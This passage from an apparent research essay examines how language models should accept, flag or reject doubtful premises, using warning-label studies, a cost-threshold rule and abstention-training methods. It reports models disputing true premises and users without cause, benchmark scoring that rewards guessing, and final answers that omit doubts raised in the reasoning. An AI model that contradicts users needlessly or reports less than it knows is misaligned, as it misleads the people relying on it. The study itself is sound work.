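A model that disputes some premises may also change how users interpret its silence about others. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found a similar effect with warning labels on news. They showed 5,271 people 24 headlines, half of them false. Some people saw six of the false headlines with a label saying fact-checkers disputed them. The labels lowered the perceived accuracy of those six by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and made unlabeled headlines, true or false, seem more accurate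 by about 0.01.

Both effects were larger in a second experiment on sharing, which put a bold "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines. Without any stamps, people would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. With stamps, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones but 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. If those rates stayed constant, stamping fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase the sharing of false news. The rates would probably change, though, because people should read less into a missing stamp when stamps are rare.

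The effect disappeared when the researchers also stamped most of the true headlines "TRUE". People could then infer that nobody had checked the headlines without a stamp.

A user who has seen a model dispute several false premises could reasonably take its silence about the next one as approval. Kaplan made a similar argument about databases in 1978. If users read silence this way, catching more false premises makes each missed one more misleading. The model could reduce the problem by saying which important premises it has confirmed, although confirming every premise would be tedious.

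A general warning can also make people doubt true headlines. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2019), Clayton, Blair and colleagues showed some of their 2,994 participants a message about misleading articles, modeled on one from Facebook. On a four-point scale, the warning lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 0.08 and of true ones by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

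Labels on particular headlines worked better than a general warning. With neither, people rated 29% of false headlines as somewhat or very accurate. That fell to 19% with a "Disputed" label and 16% with a "Rated false" label. The labels didn't reduce belief in unlabeled true headlines. When people got both the general warning and "Rated false" labels, the warning no longer reduced belief in true headlines, perhaps because knowing which claims were in doubt reassured people about the rest.

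A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is like the general warning, and a flag on the zinc retraction is like a specific label. The comparison favors flags, but the study labeled only false headlines, so its results don't measure the harm of labeling a true one.

### When most alarms are false

Frequent false alarms can also make people ignore the correct ones. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) studied this in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, using a simulated chemical plant. Students did mental arithmetic while an alarm system checked the quality of containers. The students could send each container for rework or let it pass. The researchers varied how often the alarms were right, from 10% to 90%, and told the students the figure after they had practiced with the system.

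In the first experiment, students had no way to check an alarm. Of the 35 whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. This is sensible if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, as they were in this experiment, but it means missing nearly all the real faults the system detects. Another 16 responded to some alarms and not others, and the remaining three responded to nearly all of them.

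This may be a realistic risk for premise checking. With the optimized Cancer-Myth prompt, only about 29% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's objections would be right if 13% of premises were false. Users whose true premises the model kept disputing would soon notice that its objections were often wrong.

The results changed when Manzey and colleagues let students look up the true state of a container. Each check took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. Students checked most alarms even when only 10% were right, and nobody in the two groups with the least reliable alarms ignored more than 90%. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference. Because checking took time, students whose alarms were right half the time or less completed fewer arithmetic tasks than those in the first experiment.

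Researchers disagree about whether false alarms also affect how people act when there is no alert. Manzey and colleagues found no sign of this, but *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) reports that false alarms influence how many precautions people take at those times. If the same is true of chatbots, a model that often disputes true premises would lose some of its users' trust even when it correctly accepts one.

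### From headlines to a user's own premise

People in the headline studies judged claims that a researcher had chosen, whereas the zinc asker already takes the retraction for granted and may defend it more strongly. Politically agreeable headlines offer a partial test, since people are inclined to believe them. Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings reduced belief in these headlines more than in disagreeable ones, while Clayton and colleagues found no consistent difference. So warnings don't seem to be less effective for claims people are inclined to believe. However, Clayton and colleagues point out that many of their headlines were probably new to participants, which would make them easier to give up than a long-held belief.

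The results on wrong "false" verdicts probably carry over best, because a model that rejects a premise also gives an explicit verdict. They apply to users who know about the retraction only from a headline or a conversation, but less well to users who have the retraction notice open, because the notice is much better evidence than the model's denial.

The evidence on silent acceptance is less direct. The eyewitness studies involve presuppositions but not a user's existing beliefs, while the chatbot study involves beliefs about claims but gives explicit verdicts. Together they make it plausible that an answer built on a false premise strengthens the user's belief in it, but they don't show by how much. Even if the answer doesn't strengthen the belief, the user loses a chance to be corrected. In the GPT 5.1 study, a correct "false" verdict lowered trust by about 0.8 points on the five-point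 scale, which gives a rough idea of what a user misses when a model could have corrected a premise but didn't.

Neither kind of study measures what people go on to do. Pennycook and colleagues cite evidence that stated willingness to share a headline correlates with how often people share it on Twitter, so the sharing results probably reflect some real behavior. People may check more carefully before making a bigger decision, such as dropping a trial from a review or changing a treatment.

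### What makes each mistake more costly

High stakes make both mistakes more harmful, but not always equally. If a reporter is writing about the zinc trial's supposed retraction, silent acceptance could lead to a false accusation against the researchers, while a false alarm might only prompt a call to the journal. In medicine, either mistake can be serious. A patient may keep a dangerous misconception if the model accepts it, or doubt a doctor's correct advice if the model disputes it.

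An editor who handled the retraction will dismiss the model's denial and lose only a little time and some trust in its next objection. A reader who only half-remembers a headline is more likely to give up a true belief. But general knowledge of a subject may not protect people from false alarms the way knowing the particular fact does. Clayton and colleagues found that people with more political knowledge believed fewer false headlines, but found no convincing evidence that this knowledge changed how they responded to warning labels.

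A false premise that doesn't affect the answer, like the wrong year for the zinc trial, usually does less harm, but it can still do some. The barn was irrelevant to how fast the sports car was going, yet some students still remembered it a week later. A user could likewise pick up an incidental error in one conversation and rely on it in another.

A false alarm does much less harm when it is easy to check, as the chemical plant experiments suggest, provided that the check is independent of the model. Si, Goyal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared models with search engines as aids to fact-checking and found that models' explanations help people except when the explanations are convincingly wrong. A link to the journal's page for the zinc trial would therefore be more useful than a persuasive explanation, which can't replace an independent check.

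Being able to check helps less when a model silently accepts a false premise, because nothing prompts the user to check. Students using Manzey and colleagues' alarm system could also check when there was no alarm, but they did so least often when the lack of an alarm was nearly always correct. A user who rarely catches a model accepting a false premise has equally little reason to look up the retraction.

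## Choosing between accepting, flagging and rejecting

The best reply to a doubtful premise depends on how likely the premise is to be false and how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the premise is false, M the cost of silent acceptance and F the cost of rejecting a true premise. Accepting a true premise or rejecting a false one costs nothing. On average, accepting then costs p × M and rejecting costs (1 − p) × F. If the model has only these two options, it should reject when

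p > F / (F + M)

If silently accepting a false premise is as bad as flagging a true one, the model should flag a premise when it is more than 50% likely to be false. If silent acceptance is three times as bad, the threshold is 25%.

A flag gives the model a third option. Let h be its cost, which covers the user's time and any confidence in a true premise that the flag takes away. For now, assume that a flag costs the same whether or not the premise is true. Flagging is cheaper than accepting when p is above h/M, and cheaper than rejecting when p is below 1 − h/F. The model should therefore:

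- accept if p is below h/M
- flag if p is between h/M and 1 − h/F
- reject if p is above 1 − h/F

The middle range, where flagging is the best reply, exists only if the expected loss from flagging, h, is less than MF/(M + F). That is the expected loss from either accepting or rejecting when the two are equally good, which is where flagging is most likely to beat both.

For the zinc question, suppose that M is 10, F is 8 and h is 2. The model should then accept the premise if the chance that it is false is below 20%, flag it between 20% and 75%, and reject it above 75%. Under the assumptions used earlier, that chance after an empty search was 16% with a coverage of 0.2 and 60% with a coverage of 0.9. The table gives the average loss from each reply.

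| Chance that the premise is false | M | Accept | Flag | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 10 | **1.6** | 2 | 6.7 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | **2** | 3.2 |
| 16% | 40 | 6.4 | **2** | 6.7 |

If there is a 16% chance that the premise is false, the model should answer normally. At 60%, it should flag the retraction as doubtful. If it couldn't flag, its best reply would be to deny the retraction. The last row represents a medical decision, where silently accepting a false premise might do four times as much harm. That lowers the threshold for flagging to 5%, so the model should flag the retraction even at 16%.

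A model can answer normally without inventing a reason for the retraction. If it knows of none, it can say "I don't know why the journal retracted it", which still treats the retraction as real.

These values are only illustrations, since nobody has measured them for questions like this one. The thresholds depend only on the ratios between the values, so they would stay the same if all three doubled.

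A flag may do less harm when the premise is false than when it is true, because it can lead the user to check and find the error. If the harm from a flag is h₁ when the premise is true and h₀ when it is false, flagging is best for p between h₁/(M + h₁ − h₀) and (F − h₁)/(F − h₁ + h₀). With h₁ at 2 and h₀ at 1, the range for the zinc question widens to 18%–86%. But a badly worded flag could do more harm when the premise is false, as the headline study with ChatGPT 3.5 suggests. If h₀ were 4, the range would shrink to 25%–60%.

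### Chow's reject option

This rule is a version of one that Chow worked out in 1970 for when a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, should decline to choose. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the form for two categories. The penalty is 1 for a wrong choice and c for declining, where c is less than 0.5. The classifier chooses a category if that category's probability is above 1 − c, and otherwise declines.

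Setting M and F to 1 and h to c in the premise rule gives the same thresholds. In this literature, "rejection" means declining to decide, so it corresponds to flagging a premise, not rejecting it.

### When a search is worth its cost

A search is worth making if it reduces the expected loss from the reply by more than the time and money spent on the search. To calculate the reduction, the model can find the reply with the lowest expected loss for each possible search result, weight that loss by the probability of the result, and add up the weighted losses. It can then subtract the total from the expected loss of the best reply without a search.

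Before any search, the premise of the zinc question has a 13% chance of being false. With M at 10, the best reply is to accept, with an expected loss of 1.3. If coverage is 0.9, a search finds support for the retraction 78.3% of the time, and the model can then accept with no loss (assuming again that searches never find support for false premises). The other 21.7% of the time, the search finds nothing and the model should flag, with a loss of 2. Searching therefore reduces the expected loss to 0.217 × 2, or about 0.43. This makes a search worthwhile if the search itself adds a loss of less than 0.87, which is a little less than half the loss from a flag.

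A search has value only if some result would change the reply. With a coverage of 0.2, the search is worth nothing. The model accepts the premise whether or not the search finds support, since finding nothing raises the chance that the premise is false to only 16%. When M is 40, however, the model would flag the premise without searching. The same search is then worth about 0.35, because it sometimes confirms the retraction and makes the flag unnecessary.

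A search can reduce the expected loss by no more than the expected loss of the best reply without it, since even perfect information would only bring that loss to zero. For the zinc question, this limit starts at 1.3 and rises to 2 after an empty search raises the chance of a false premise to 60%. A model therefore has more reason to open the journal's own page after an unsuccessful web search.

### Base rates and flagging everything

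A model that can't estimate p for each premise can still apply the rule to the group of premises it challenges, using the share that are false in place of p. With the challenge prompt in Wagner's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B disputed 74% of false premises and 57% of sound questions. If 13% of the questions had false premises, 1,000 questions would produce about 96 correct challenges and 496 wrong ones, so about 16% of the challenges would be right. When a probe was used to select which questions got the prompt, the rates were 42% and 14%, which would make about 31% of the challenges right.

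Both figures are below 44%, the point above which rejecting carries a lower penalty than accepting when M is 10 and F is 8. But a model could treat the same challenges as flags instead of rejections. The table shows the total penalty per 1,000 questions, assuming that every objection to a false premise corrects it.

| Policy | M = 10 | M = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every premise | 1,300 | 5,200 |
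| Flag every premise | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Challenge prompt for all questions, premises rejected | 4,310 | 5,320 |
| Challenge prompt for all questions, premises flagged | 1,520 | 2,540 |
| Challenge prompt where the probe chose, premises rejected | 1,730 | 3,990 |
| Challenge prompt where the probe chose, premises flagged | 1,110 | 3,370 |

When M is 10, using the probe's signal to flag premises reduces losses, but using it to reject them increases losses. When M is 40, flagging everything gives the lowest losses. In general, flagging everything is better than accepting everything when the base rate is above h/M, which is 20% when M is 10 and 5% when M is 40.

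However, these totals assume that flags work equally well when every answer has one. Users may learn to ignore constant flags, as many students in the chemical plant experiment did with unreliable alarms. Suppose that M is 40 and that users pay so little attention to constant flags that a flag prevents only half the harm of a false premise. The total for flagging everything would then be about 4,600, which is higher than the total for flagging only the premises that the probe picks out, provided users still pay attention to those rarer flags.

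The results also depend heavily on how often premises are false. About a quarter of CREPE's questions contain a false premise, and at that rate half of the probe-guided challenges would be right. With M at 10, rejecting the challenged premises would be slightly better than accepting everything.

When false premises are rare, a low false-alarm rate matters more than catching every one. *RPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of requests for recommendations, gave 11 models 400 pairs of requests that differed only in one false premise. The models disputed 24 of 4,400 sound requests (0.55%) and caught 2,176 of 4,400 false premises (49%). If 13% of requests contained a false premise, about 93% of the models' objections would be right, which is enough to justify rejecting the premises outright. The models may have raised so few false alarms because they could compare the premise with context in the prompt,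 which the zinc question lacks.

### If the probability is wrong

All these thresholds assume that the model's estimate of p is accurate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed poorly when the estimates were far off.

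The option to flag reduces the harm from such errors. Suppose that a model overestimates its coverage and puts the chance of a false premise at 60% when it should be 33%. With only two options, it would deny the retraction, for a true expected loss of 5.3 instead of the 3.3 from accepting. If it can also flag, it flags the premise at either probability, because both fall in the middle range. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that Chow's rule requires knowing only which side of each threshold the probability is on.

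Larger errors still matter, and an estimate that works for one kind of question may not work for another. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. Each model rated its answers, and Moon adjusted the ratings to match how often such answers were right. Software outside the model then released an answer only if its adjusted rating was above a threshold. When Moon based the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with many obscure subjects, the system scored worse at a 75% threshold than it would have by never answering.

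Stating the confidence threshold in the prompt had little effect on these models. A line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Even when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right, the threshold barely affected whether they answered or abstained.

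Frontier models respond better but still answer too often. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% each would have scored higher by never answering. These tests concern answers, not premises, but they suggest that a developer who wants a model to apply particular thresholds should use separate software to compare p with them, and should measure p on the service's own questions.

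### If the costs differ between users

A false alarm harms some users much more than others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a penalty for declining that varies from case to case, which can account for this difference. The hard part is estimating that penalty from a short message.

Developers' published guidance is less specific than the rule requires. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI only ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Suppose that the penalties for the two mistakes, M and F, are both 3 and the penalty for a flag, h, is 2. A flag is then better than either mistake, but it is never the best reply, because the better of accepting and rejecting has an average penalty of at most 1.5.

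A rough estimate of the losses is often enough to choose a reply. If the premise has a 60% chance of being false, a flag with a loss of 2 is the best reply for any user whose M is above 3.3 and whose F is above 5. At 16%, the main question is whether M is above 12.5.

If the model can't tell users apart, it should use values averaged across all of them. Suppose one in ten people who ask the zinc question faces a medical decision with an M of 40, and M is 10 for everyone else. The average M is 13, which lowers the threshold for flagging from 20% to about 15%. The model should then flag the premise for everyone at 16%, although most of them would be better off without the flag.

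### If honesty rules out some replies

One could object that a model shouldn't presuppose something it doubts, even if doing so would cause little harm. This objection has some merit, because someone who reads "I don't know why the journal retracted it" will reasonably conclude that the model thinks there was a retraction.

Taken strictly, though, this principle would forbid nearly every answer, since a model can be certain of very few premises. Any workable version therefore needs a threshold for acceptable doubt too, but one that wouldn't rise when the stakes are low. For example, a rule against presupposing anything with more than a 10% chance of being false would require the model to flag a premise with a 16% chance of being false, even for a user with nothing at stake.

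Honesty also limits when a model should reject a premise. Given the harm assigned to each error in the zinc question, rejecting the premise does the least expected harm when the model is 80% sure it is false. But "no journal retracted this trial" conveys more confidence than 80%. An honest model would keep flagging the premise until it had enough evidence to deny it outright.

So a concern for honesty widens the range for flagging at both ends. A sensible compromise is to set the thresholds by the harm each kind of error would do, but only within limits set by honesty. The model would then flag more true premises. Of every 100 premises flagged at a 16% chance of being false, 84 would be true.

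### How scoring rewards guessing

A model learns whatever thresholds its training rewards, good or bad. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

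They propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 0 points for abstaining. If an answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

How a model is scored can determine which safeguards its developer keeps. In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if the answers conflicted. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have abandoned it. With a penalty of 1 point for each error, the same safeguard raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

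The formula also helps interpret a model's default behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B tended to answer unless its confidence fell below about 39%. This threshold is best only if a wrong answer loses about 0.6 points for every point a right answer gains, so it would suit a quiz better than a medical question.

A similar score would work for premises. Each reply's score is the loss from a flag minus the loss from that reply, so a flag scores 0. With M at 10, F at 8 and h at 2, answering a sound question normally or correcting a false premise earns 2 points. Silently accepting a false premise loses 8 points, and rejecting a sound one loses 6. These penalties are four and three times the reward, which corresponds to confidence targets of 80% for accepting and 75% for rejecting. A model that maximizes this score will accept a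 premise when the probability that it is false is below 20% and reject it when that probability is above 75%, as the rule requires.

### Training on false premises alone

This score works only if some of the training questions are sound. If every question has a false premise, rejection always earns 2 points, so the model can get the highest score by rejecting every premise. The Qwen model fine-tuned on Cancer-Myth came close to doing this when it disputed all 100 sound questions in its test.

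Even a small set of one-sided examples can have this effect. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. About 250 of the roughly 940,000 training examples reject false claims about inventions. In one, the answer to "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" is that he didn't. The trained model also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

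The researchers trained further models with different mixes of examples. Removing the examples of rejection or adding questions about real inventions reduced the wrong denials, and every model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Tülu 3 learned to make these wrong denials by imitating written answers, not from rewards, but including questions with true premises should help in both kinds of training.

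Murray and colleagues also searched for prompts that lead frontier models to contradict users without good reason and found some for every model they tested. In one example, a user described earning a doctorate, and the model objected that the names in the story were too generic to verify easily.

*Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023), which introduced FalseQA, trained models on pairs of false-premise and sound questions, and measured both how many false premises the models caught and how often their objections were right.

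An even mix prevents blanket denial but can still make a model too suspicious. Suppose half of the training questions have false premises, and the model learns to estimate p from them. After an empty search with a coverage of 0.9, it would put the chance of a false premise at 91% and learn to reject the premise. In a service with a 13% base rate, the chance after the same search result is only 60%, and the model should flag the premise. Developers should therefore train on a realistic mix of questions or correct the model's estimates for the difference in base rates.

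### Rewards for abstaining at the right time

Several recent methods teach models to abstain using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its answers receive. In *TruthRL* (2025), a reward that treated abstaining like a wrong answer quickly eliminated nearly all abstention. *TruthRL* instead proposes a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this sets the same threshold for every question, since answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct.

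Fixed rewards of this kind can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) describes training runs in which the model began abstaining on almost everything. Once all its attempts at a question were abstentions, they received the same score, so the model could not learn from them.

Some methods therefore vary the reward for abstaining. *TIAR* sets it at 1 for a question the model always gets wrong, 0 for one it gets right half the time and −1 for one it always gets right. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a similar idea for models that search, and adjusts the reward if the model abstains too often or too rarely. Varying the reward gives a stronger training signal on very easy and very hard questions. But under *TIAR*'s reward, the model still earns the most by answering whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. That threshold is too low when a wrong answer is several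 times worse than an unnecessary abstention.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining lets developers directly control the trade-off between accuracy and made-up answers. But each setting produces a model with one fixed risk tolerance. An assistant with many kinds of users would ideally follow whatever confidence target the prompt contains.

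*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt to train a single model to do this failed. The training method scored several attempts at the same question, subtracted the average score from each and divided by the standard deviation. Suppose that four of eight attempts are right. With a confidence target of 50%, right answers score 1 and wrong ones score −1, while with a target of 90%, they score 1 and −9. The method converts both sets of scores to 1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect.

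He and colleagues removed the division. The large penalties then made training unstable, so the researchers gradually scaled down all the scores at high targets. This doesn't change the point at which answering becomes worthwhile. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, the abstention rate of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

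That is clear progress, although the model missed the 90% target. It also worked much worse for obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, even the 30-billion-parameter version fell an average of 37 percentage points short of its targets. The researchers suggest that mistakes on such questions often come from missing knowledge, which is also the problem with the zinc question.

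Whether a model trained to abstain does so can also depend on incidental wording in the prompt. Moon fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow confidence targets of 50% and 90%. At a target of 75%, which was not used in training, the model answered only 1% of questions. When the prompt also included an instruction to reply in a few words, it answered more than 90% of them.

None of these methods specifically rewards flagging a premise. A model trained to abstain could answer the zinc question with "I don't know why the journal retracted it" and receive full credit, even if the retraction never happened. Scoring that teaches a model to flag doubtful premises has to distinguish doubt about the answer from doubt about the premise.

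## Wording a reply that leaves the premise open

To leave the premise of the zinc question open, a reply has to express doubt about whether the retraction happened, not just about why.

Suppose the model remembers the zinc trial and several later papers that cite it, remembers no retraction, and has no search tool. It could reply in any of these ways:

- Conditional answer: "If the journal retracted the trial, its notice should give the reason."
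- Statement of recall: "I remember this trial and some papers that cite it, but I don't recall a retraction."
- Clarifying question: "Where did you read about a retraction?"
- Partial answer: "The trial gave some patients zinc lozenges and others a placebo, and recorded how long their colds lasted."
- Denial: "No journal retracted this trial."

### What each reply commits the model to

A model can answer conditionally, stating only what follows if the premise is true. "If the journal retracted the trial, the retraction was due to faked data" doesn't imply that there was a retraction. But the "if" has to apply to the doubtful claim. "If faked data was the reason for the retraction, the authors should apologize" is also a conditional, but it still assumes the retraction happened.

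A model can still invent details in a reply with a well-placed "if". In "If the journal retracted the trial, it was probably because reviewers found errors in how patients were assigned to groups," the model doesn't assert a retraction, but it makes up the same reason it would have given under silent acceptance. Such a specific cause suggests knowledge of this case, and the user may remember the cause and forget the "if". If no retraction happened, there was no cause to guess. A safer conditional relies on general knowledge, such as what a retraction notice contains, or tells the user what to do: "If you find a notice, check whether it affects the results you want to use." It still fails a user who mainly needs to know whether the retraction happened.

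A statement such as "I don't recall a retraction" is about the model's memory, and the user has to work out what it implies about the trial. The user will probably infer that a retraction is unlikely, but a model that knows almost nothing about the trial could truthfully say the same thing. Such a model can correct that impression by adding "and I might not know if there had been one".

Small changes in wording can turn a report about the model's memory into a claim about the world. The table shows what would make each version false.

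| Wording | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| "I don't recall a retraction." | The model does recall one. |
| "I checked the journal's page and found no notice." | The page shows a notice, or the model didn't check. |
| "There is no record of a retraction." | A notice exists anywhere. |
| "No journal retracted this trial." | A journal retracted it. |

"There is no record of that" is a much stronger claim than "I don't recall that", though the two can sound alike. It is nearly a denial, since journals normally publish a notice when they retract a paper, and it suggests that somebody has searched the records. In the earlier example of an empty search with a coverage of 0.9, the retraction was real about 40% of the time. "My search found no notice" would be true even in those cases, when "there is no record" would be false.

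A clarifying question can presuppose the premise that the model doubts. Suppose a user says that a 2016 trial was retracted. If the model asks only "Which 2016 trial do you mean?", the user may conclude that it accepts the retraction. "Did you see the retraction notice?" also presupposes that a notice exists, just as "the broken headlight" in Loftus's question presupposed that there was one. "Did you see a retraction notice?" leaves open whether a notice exists.

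Asking the user about the premise works best when the answer would change the reply. A user who has the notice open can paste it in, which settles the matter, but one who half-remembers a headline may have no answer, and the exchange will have taken an extra turn without helping them. If the prompt comes from an automated program, there may be nobody to answer.

A partial answer is honest about everything it covers, but what it omits can mislead the user. A model that describes the trial without mentioning the retraction seems to accept the premise. The zinc question also asks only why the trial was retracted, so the model can answer little of it without relying on the premise. A partial answer works better for a question with two parts, such as "Why was the 2016 zinc trial retracted, and do zinc lozenges work?" The model can answer the second part from other trials, provided it also says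 it doubts that the 2016 trial was retracted.

If the model denies the premise, the user will assume it has grounds for doing so. A denial is the right reply if the journal's current page shows no retraction, but a model relying only on memory can easily deny a true premise. A softer version, "You may be thinking of a different trial", has a similar problem to the bad conditional, because the model may be inventing an explanation for a mistake the user never made.

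### Hedges that reach the user

Most research on verbal uncertainty concerns doubt about an answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But...*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. Depending on the participant, the engine's answers contained no hedges, or began with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" or impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but".

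First-person hedges made people less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it, and more accurate in their own answers. An exploratory analysis suggests that they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. "I don't recall a retraction" is therefore preferable to "there is no record of a retraction" both because it is more accurate and because people may pay more attention to it. However, the experiment didn't test doubts about a premise.

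Without such hedges, people tend to trust models too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, computed from token probabilities. With the models' default explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

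Both gaps narrowed when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence, so people can use verbal uncertainty if it is accurate. The effect of length is also a reason to be wary of long conditional answers, since three paragraphs on why the journal might have retracted the trial could make the retraction seem better established.

Whether models supply accurate hedges is a separate question. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared how firmly a model states a claim with how consistently it makes that claim when it answers the same question repeatedly. They define the faithfulness of a response as

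1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence| over its claims

Suppose a model states an answer flatly, for a decisiveness of 1, but contradicts it in 40% of repeated attempts, for a confidence of 0.6. Its faithfulness score is 0.6. If it had added "I think", and readers took that to mean about 60% sure, the score would be 1. The measure penalizes too much hedging as well as too little. The tested models usually answered decisively even when their repeated answers conflicted. Prompts that asked for uncertainty produced more hedges, but the hedges matched the models' confidence poorly.

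*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later tested many more models and found that most still failed and that standard prompts helped only slightly. The paper's own prompts, which draw on research into how people monitor their own thinking, improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to the originals 83% of the time.

When the premise is suspect, though, a perfectly faithful hedge can apply to the wrong claim. Suppose a model answers the zinc question ten times and gives errors in the data as the reason eight times. "It was probably because of errors in the data" would match its confidence in that reason, but all ten answers assume a retraction. To measure doubt about the premise, researchers would have to ask the model repeatedly whether the journal retracted the trial. If it answered yes only half the time, any reply that treated the retraction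 as settled would have a gap of 0.5 on that claim, even if it hedged the reason carefully.

### Scoring the reply as well as the detection

Two benchmarks from September 2026 examine whether a model objects to a doubtful premise and how it responds. *RPCBench* contains 4,623 requests for recommendations, each with a problem in its premises. The model sees some of the user's history and data on the items it can recommend. In 1,020 requests, the problem is a premise that the model can't verify. For instance, a user wants a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the data don't include type size.

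The premise that the book has large type resembles the zinc retraction, because it may well be true. It is easier to handle, though, since the catalog is in the prompt and the model can see exactly what it covers. The model can safely say "Type size isn't listed", but it can't safely say "there is no record of a retraction" because it can't see every record.

Three language models graded each reply on whether it detected the problem, diagnosed the cause, handled the problem well and stayed faithful to the data. A reply could handle the problem by repairing the request or answering conditionally, by asking for information, or by refusing. The overall score is the detection rate multiplied by the harmonic mean of the diagnosis and handling scores, so a model that detects problems but responds badly scores low. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the most problems (60.0%) but ranked seventh of 11 overall.

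On average, the models noticed 77% of the unverifiable premises, but only 10% of the requests that lacked a necessary detail. When they noticed any kind of problem, they handled it fairly well, scoring an average of 0.79 out of 1. That handling score is least reliable for unverifiable premises, where human graders agreed with the automatic ones only 42% of the time, compared with 96% on whether a reply noticed the problem. The two human graders agreed with each other on about 97% of all their grades, so the problem seems to be mainly the automatic grading. A developer who trained a model on the automatic grades for handling could reward the wrong replies.

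Replies to unverifiable premises also had the highest rate of fabrication, at 18%. That figure probably overstates how often models made things up, because the graders counted any outside information as fabrication, even if it was true.

Across seven models whose reasoning was available, the final answers left out 27% of the problems identified in the reasoning. The figure was 12% for unverifiable premises and 73% for missing details. The output limit of 6,000 tokens may have left too little room in some answers, since the longest tenth of the reasoning had a median length of 4,855 tokens. Still, the result fits Yona and colleagues' finding that models often don't express their uncertainty in what they write.

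An assistant can sometimes reasonably leave a doubt out of its reply. For example, a user asks which of two weight benches is better for heavy lifting but doesn't say how much weight the bench must hold. One bench has a listed limit of 600 pounds, and the other has no listed limit. A sensible assistant could recommend the first and state its limit without asking a clarifying question, since the user can then see whether 600 pounds is enough.

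In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user keeps repeating a false premise. They showed 1,080 pictures to 20 models that can read images, and asked ten questions about each picture. The first three questions described an object correctly. The other seven all contained the same mistake, such as calling a train a bus. Two language models judged whether each reply corrected the mistake.

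The models corrected about 56% of mistakes about what an object was, 41% of those about a visible property such as its color, and 15% of those about its location. When the researchers tried different wrong words, the gap between location and the other two types remained, but the gap between object and property mistakes did not. Differences between models were fairly stable across the seven turns, although some models corrected the first mistake and then left more of the later ones uncorrected.

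The models "corrected" only about 1% of the accurate descriptions. But those descriptions always came first, so the test doesn't show whether a model "corrects" accurate descriptions more often after a user has made a mistake.

Ma and colleagues deliberately don't count cooperation as an error. If someone asks what color the bus is and points at the only vehicle in the picture, a train, "It's red" may be all they need. The scoring also counts a quiet repair, such as "The train is red", as a correction. A model can't make that kind of repair with the zinc question because it doesn't know the truth. It can do something similar in later turns by writing "the reported retraction", without repeating the whole flag or accepting the premise. The benchmark's images contradict its false premises, so it doesn't test whether models do this when the evidence is incomplete.

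### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

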